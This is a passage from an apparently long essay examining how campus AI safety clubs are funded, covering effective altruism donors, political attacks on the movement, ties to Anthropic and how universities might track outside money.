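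Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, rather than the dangers billionaires talk about. Students' comments at the October walkouts support this. If the donors were paying to frighten the public about extinction, they seem to have had little success.

Weiss-Blatt's narrower, more defensible conclusion was that the ecosystem was "top down" rather than a grassroots movement. Among campus groups, this is true of most of the funding and increasingly of the search for founders, but not of the students who apply to reading groups or the founders who became interested on their own. Adelstein replied that her map shows hundreds of separate organisations that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. That is a fair objection to the word "complex", but it doesn't answer the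 point about money, because separate organisations can all depend on one donor.

Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". Fortune (2025) quotes him accusing safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. He had a point about who gets a vote, since a company that changes its practices because of a Californian law will often change them everywhere, and people in other states had no say in that law. But SB 53 wasn't sneaked in, because legislators debated it in public for months, and Congress can pass a national rule if it wants one.

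An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation saw enormous potential and unprecedented risks in AI, and that it supported nonpartisan work. Sacks, whose former job included setting AI policy, had spent his career among technology investors. He can't reasonably treat a donor's money as proof of bad faith while treating his own background as irrelevant, although his interests don't make him wrong.

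### The memo about effective altruism

In September 2026, after several AI executives called for slower development, the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised Trump, repeated his charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex.

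A memo then circulated in the White House, accusing the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and preferring "shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House, so AFP's description of it as a White House memo is misleading. Its main target was Dario Amodei, whom it presents as one of the people who built the EA network.

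The word "pipeline" is partly justified. Coefficient Giving's staff openly describe how a student can go from a university club to a retreat, a fellowship and then a job, and they regard this as a success. The memo's writer could reasonably ask whether one movement should supply so many of the people who advise governments on AI. The movement's politics make the question more pressing for conservatives. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that 70% of effective altruists lean left. A Republican student might feel out of place in a club that grew out of such a movement, even if nobody there mentioned politics.

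The rest of the memo is much less careful. It brings in abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them with Amodei. Singer, a philosopher who helped to inspire effective altruism, replies in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists neglect living people, but it doesn't address how much influence they should have over AI policy.

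*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted by Hindustan Times, calls the attacks on effective altruism "too crude" and says critics find it easier to go after the people than the argument. It also says effective altruists reach some odd conclusions by treating ethics as an optimisation problem. A campus AI safety group doesn't have to defend all of these conclusions to worry about AI-assisted bioweapons.

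The attacks may not have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She also reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign started. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to explain the movement, because people were now curious about it.

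### Ties to Anthropic

Sacks considers the AI safety movement too hostile to AI companies, as does the memo, while others think it is too close to them, particularly to Anthropic. Both sides can cite the marriage of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The memo calls such ties "the Anthropic knot" and treats them as a sign that effective altruists captured the company, but a critic of AI companies could equally see them as a sign of Anthropic's control over its critics.

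Some funders also have financial ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Through their philanthropy, both men have also financed much of the work on whether companies like Anthropic are safe. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017, when Dario Amodei worked there, and disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. A funder in that position should at least disclose the relationship, and many would also have kept Karnofsky out of the decision.

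Anthropic's leaders play down their connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term, and Dario insists he isn't a member of the movement, according to Curi and Caputo. Both could be sincere, since people drift away from movements, but an investor's shares and a brother-in-law's job are still ties to it.

Students mostly encounter these ties indirectly. A member of the Harvard group might attend a talk by an Anthropic researcher, apply for a project with a mentor from an AI company, and hope for a job at one after graduation. The student may then avoid criticising Anthropic without being told to, because they have come to admire the people who work there or because they decide that an angry article isn't worth the risk to an application. This seems a more serious threat to independence than any condition on a grant, because it wouldn't appear in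 a grant form or budget.

But people with much more to lose have criticised AI companies. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, although he had already resigned from Anthropic. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" still worked for AI companies. The priorities listed by Tallinn's fund include restrictions on AI development, which could reduce the value of an AI company's shares. The Salient notes disapprovingly that graduates of Harvard's effective altruism club founded initiatives such as the Midas Project, a persistent critic of OpenAI.

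The two best-known disputes between young activists' organisations and an AI company, Encode's and the Midas Project's, were both with OpenAI rather than Anthropic. This might reflect the movement's friendships, or it could equally be because OpenAI was the company that changed its legal structure and sent the subpoenas. A better test of independence would be whether student groups criticise Anthropic when it weakens a safety commitment, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

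### When company staff become the donors

Employees of AI companies may soon fund much more of the movement. Leicht, who sympathises with AI safety, expects many of them to become very rich when their companies sell shares to the public. He compares the money to the Nile's annual flood, which ruined Egypt's crops unless people had dug enough channels to carry the water to their fields.

Leicht worries that only a handful of AI safety political organisations in Washington are ready to receive large donations. They share a strategy and a broad alliance against federal preemption, which makes it hard for them to accept a compromise. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with them on another issue, such as copyright or privacy, may conclude that speaking up will only bring hostile adverts. With nobody else to give to, donors would then strengthen the existing groups. Leicht doesn't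 blame these groups for choosing a strategy, but he wants donors to fund organisations with several different strategies, including organisations that can appeal to both parties.

His argument applies fairly well to campuses. Money from AI company employees could free student groups from relying on Moskovitz. But if Kairos also distributed the new money, students would still have to satisfy the same staff. It would be healthier if some donors funded clubs directly, or backed a second organisation with different ideas about what a club should do. That organisation might, for example, fund groups that want to lobby or to study AI and employment.

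A donor with a fortune in Anthropic shares also has a reason to dislike anything that would lower the share price, such as a long pause in AI development. Many donors would support a pause anyway, and those who sell their shares lose the incentive. A student group that takes money from donors who still own shares should disclose this, especially if it hosts debates about pausing.

### Outside money in other student politics

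Conservative students had wealthy outside supporters long before most AI safety clubs existed. In *The Channels of Student Activism* (2022), the sociologists Amy Binder and Jeffrey Kidder compared politically active students on the left and right at four American public universities. They found that national organisations outside the university, such as Turning Point USA, drew conservative students into activism by offering money, training, speakers and a route into political careers. Progressive students got more of their support from inside the university, through courses, campus centres and sympathetic staff, but they got less help turning activism into a job.

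Binder and Kidder argue that students on both sides make their own choices, but the organisations around them make some choices easier than others. This is a more useful way to think about AI safety clubs than asking whether someone else controls the students. For example, nobody makes a computer science student apply to SPAR instead of writing to a senator, but the club's organisers know people who work at SPAR and may not know anyone in the senator's office.

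AI safety groups resemble the conservative clubs in their sources of money and the careers they offer, but the outside organisations want different things. A national political group benefits when a student stages a confrontation that gets on television, whereas Kairos counts how many people take jobs in AI safety. lukeprog also argues that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people working for years out of public view. Students who absorb that message will probably become more cautious rather than more provocative. This could explain why so few campus safety groups endorsed bills or joined the walkouts, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving told them not to.

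Some safety groups are also starting to get support from within their universities, as Binder and Kidder found among student activists on the left. Georgia Tech's group could turn to its professors and dean if Kairos lost interest. Their support could also make the group more careful about criticising Georgia Tech, for example if the university signed a large contract with an AI company.

### What universities can check

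Universities usually pay more attention to who runs a club than to who funds it. Harvard College has long required recognised student organisations to make their policy decisions without obligation to any parent organisation. HUEA would be breaking this rule if NEST chose its programme, as the Salient implies, but not if NEST only gives advice that the students can ignore, as Bluhm says. The rule is sensible because it lets a club accept outside money while limiting what the donor gets in return.

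Independence is hard to enforce because the person best placed to notice a problem is often a faculty adviser, and few professors have time to supervise a club closely. Students would probably resent one who did. Pinker's praise for effective altruism appears on HUEA's website, but he didn't know about NEST.

How Kairos pays for things may also make outside funding less visible to universities. When an organiser buys dinner with a fiscal sponsor's card, the money may not pass through student union or university accounts. Groups that never register, like the one at the University of British Columbia, may not be subject to club rules at all. A university could ask each club, when it renews its registration, to list any outside organisation that gave it more than, say, $1,000 or paid someone to work with its members. The same question would cover churches, political parties and AI companies,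 and an organiser could answer it in ten minutes.
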